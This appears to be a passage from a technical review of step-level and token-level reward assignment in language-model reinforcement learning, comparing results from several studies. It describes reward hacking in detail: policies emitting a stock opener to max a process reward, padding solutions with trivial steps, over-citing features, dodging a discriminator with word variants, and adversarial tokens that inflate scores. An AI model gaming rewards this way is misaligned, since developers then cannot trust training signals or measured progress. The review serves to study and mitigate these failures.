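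The choice of reward model made a larger difference than the token weights did.

| Process reward model | Accuracy with P2T |
|---|---|
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 52.4% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 50.0% |

With the Skywork model, P2T did slightly worse than undivided step scores from ReasonFlux. Wu and colleagues tested undivided scores only with ReasonFlux, so it is unclear whether the weaker models gave worse step scores, worse token maps or both. On tasks with images, one reward model raised the average from 54.9% to 57.5%, but another only to 55.3%.

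Neither Wu and colleagues nor *Rubrics to Tokens* reports repeated training runs. Both average over several responses to each test question, which reduces measurement noise but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. Zhu and colleagues repeated their main comparison, and the average for uniform credit had a standard deviation of 0.24 points between runs, only slightly more than CoCA's. They didn't report repeats for the shuffled and shared maps, but the differences in those comparisons are many times larger than this variation.

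### Training with a known correct answer

None of these experiments compares a learned map with one known to be right. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) comes closer by checking token scores against a causal test. In 500 correct solutions, it replaced tokens with the policy's second most likely choice and let the policy finish the solution. A token counted as a pivot if the answer then became wrong. Both versions of its method placed more pivots near the top of the ranking than the policy's uncertainty did. But this test is separate from training, covers only correct solutions, and uses only one continuation per token.

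Learning accurate causal credit may take a lot of compute. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trains a model to estimate each token's value using counterfactual continuations. The estimates improve as the number of continuations grows, with a scaling exponent of about −0.16. If the error follows that power law, halving it takes about 76 times as many continuations.

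Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained policies with a reward they could calculate exactly. The policies had to explain why an access-control program allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to calculate exactly which features determine each decision. The exact reward is between 0 and 1, apart from small penalties, and is high when an explanation cites all the features that matter and no others.

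They then put different errors into the reward and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each version. The table shows the exact score on new access rules. Where there are two numbers, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Reward used in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.731 |
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
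| Each feature misread with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Each feature misread with 30% probability | 0.641 |
| Only the decision checked | 0.714 |
| No penalty for citing extra features | 0.692 |
| Cited features only need to be enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

Correct detailed feedback worked much better than checking only the decision. The policy nearly always stated the right decision, so with the decision-only check, every response in the group earned the same reward in 137 of the 150 steps, leaving nothing to learn from. This supports the main argument for detailed credit, provided the credit is correct.

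A misreading rate of 15% was already enough to make the policy worse than it was before training. With ten features, that rate produces at least one mistake in about 80% of explanations. The two runs with the exact reward differed by 0.067, about half the average improvement, so a single training run can be misleading.

The last two rewards failed differently, because a policy can exploit them by citing more features. In one late explanation, the policy cited eight features when three determined the decision. Under the last reward in the table, the policy appeared to score 0.94 on the test questions while its exact score fell. Arunkumar and colleagues found that overrating bad explanations did more damage than underrating good ones. The last reward also did damage in all ten runs of a second implementation, but the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average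 of 0.218 in the original runs.

These rewards apply to whole explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure what a wrong token map would do. Developers could run the equivalent test with constraints whose violations a program can mark, such as banned words and lower-case letters. They would train one policy with rewards based on the exact positions, one with a discriminator's scores, one with those scores shuffled and one with no token rewards, using at least three random seeds for each. If the discriminator's policy did as well as the one trained on exact positions, the discriminator's remaining errors would not matter much for these constraints. If exact positions did no better than no token rewards, the gains in other experiments would need another explanation.

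### As the policy changes

The discriminator in *Rubrics to Tokens* stays fixed for all 500 training steps, while the policy's writing changes. Its training set included all of HiR-16K, the dataset that supplied the prompts for reinforcement learning, so it had already seen the instructions and constraints even when the responses were new. IFBench tests the policy on unfamiliar constraints, but the discriminator wasn't used to score those answers for training, so the results provide little evidence of its accuracy on new constraints.

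Some indirect evidence suggests that the discriminator can handle text from a different policy. The failures produced by leaving out a constraint came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the token-level term helped Llama3.2-3B-Instruct at least as much. *Rubrics to Tokens* doesn't report whether the maps became less accurate between the first step and the last.

Reward models have a similar problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. The paper also reports that a policy's internal representation of the same response changes considerably during training. Its method therefore gives the reward model information about the policy's current internal state, so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes.

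Developers could instead retrain the discriminator on recent responses. A program can label these for banned words at almost no cost, but a language model or people would have to do the new labeling for tone and factual claims. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the growth of such problems, but each round helps less.

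Updating a reward model during training doesn't always work better than leaving it fixed. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, PRIME, which updates its reward model, scored 4.7 points below P2T, whose reward model stays fixed. They suggest that PRIME's token rewards are limited by what its model learns from final answers during the run. P2T's reward model had already been trained to judge individual steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating.

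An outdated model can also be harmless if its mistakes don't change how it ranks responses. Arunkumar and colleagues trained two policies with a reward based on an old version of the access rules that was missing one rule. The policies ended with exact scores of 0.875 and 0.840, within the range of the runs trained with the exact reward. This result may not apply to discriminators, because the missing rule was an error that stayed the same during training, while a policy can learn to write text that a discriminator misjudges.

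CoCA calculates each map with the policy that wrote the response, so it has no separate model to go out of date, but its signal can still fade. If the policy learns to advise people when to see a doctor without being told to, adding that criterion to the prompt will change its predictions less, and the credit will be spread more evenly across the response. That is harmless, but the same thing may happen because the policy has become very confident in its usual answers, and then the prompt may have little effect even where those answers are wrong. In practice, the policy's predictions stayed more varied under CoCA than under standard rubric training.

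### Training too hard on step and token rewards

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising a reward after the quality it is supposed to measure has stopped improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward for good behaviour stayed at about 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length did not solve the problem, which the paper traces to the structure of the reward.

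In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition problems, with step scores from one of two process reward models as the only reward. With Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematical error for the reward model to penalise.

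To find out what the first policy had learned, they rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the apparent improvement. In an earlier test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing had lowered scores from a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. The models differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a reward model can pass a test on ordinary text and still have weaknesses that show up in training.

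These weaknesses affect attribution too. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for 100 tokens that would raise Skywork-1.5B's score when added to flawed solutions. On new problems, the tokens they found raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924. These were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". A perfectly faithful attribution of those scores would give much of the credit to the connecting words, because the reward model does depend on them. The attack had little effect on the two larger reward models.

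This was a severe test because it used a small policy, very difficult problems and no reward for correct answers. P2T combined the same Qwen reward model with a reward for the final answer, and average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 52.4%. The two experiments used different policies and problems, but the contrast suggests that rewarding the final answer is important for keeping step scores useful.

Giving more weight to the whole solution than to its steps does not always prevent padding. In *ScalePRM* (2025), one version of the reward gave 60% of the weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the average score of its steps. The policy still learned to raise its reward by writing more and more steps. Suppose one of a solution's four steps is wrong, for an average step score of 0.75. Adding four trivial but correct steps raises the average to 0.875 and the total reward by 0.05, without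 fixing the error.

A relevance discriminator could encourage similar padding. In the earlier 100-token story that had to mention a bicycle, each of the four marked tokens got a token-level advantage of +4.9. If the policy mentions bicycles three times and the discriminator marks 12 tokens, each still gets +2.7 and the other tokens get a small penalty, so training reinforces the extra mentions. They don't change the verdict, because a story with extra mentions still meets the constraint. Developers could limit the padding by rewarding only the first mention or by adding a constraint against repetition.

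When a rule forbids certain text, the policy may learn to break it in ways the discriminator misses. For example, if the rule check counts "riding" as a form of "ride" but the discriminator rarely marks it, the policy may switch from "ride" to "riding". The response would still fail, so the response-level advantage would continue to discourage both words.

### Limiting the damage

Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with a check of the outcome, but how much this protects depends on how the two are combined. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the token-level term has half the weight of the response-level term, but standardising can make it much larger than the response-level term on individual tokens. If a 100-token response breaks its only constraint and the discriminator marks a single token, that token's token-level advantage is about −9.9. Half of that is still several times the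 size of a typical response-level advantage. Capping each token's adjustment would limit the effect of a wrong mark more reliably than a small overall weight.

P2T lets a token's weight increase its step reward by at most half. Wu and colleagues also suggest giving the step and token rewards less weight when the reward model is unreliable, or increasing their weight gradually during training. CoCA keeps each criterion's total credit fixed, but that alone doesn't prevent harm, since the shuffled maps also kept it fixed and still made the policy worse.

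The training algorithm also matters. When Arunkumar and colleagues misread 15% of features, the exact score fell to 0.083 with no limit on the size of each update, but was 0.678 with a limit. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that over long training, the instability of fine-grained credit may outweigh its benefits. A gain measured after a few hundred steps therefore needs to be checked again after a few thousand.

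Training against any detector can teach a policy to evade the detector instead of stopping the behaviour, so developers should keep some checks out of training.

For constraints that a program can check, developers can measure the discriminator's precision and recall on a few hundred new responses every 50 steps. If the discriminator starts to miss more of the violations that the program finds, they can retrain it or turn off the token rewards for that constraint. They should also have people read some of the responses that pass, because padding would not show up in either measure.
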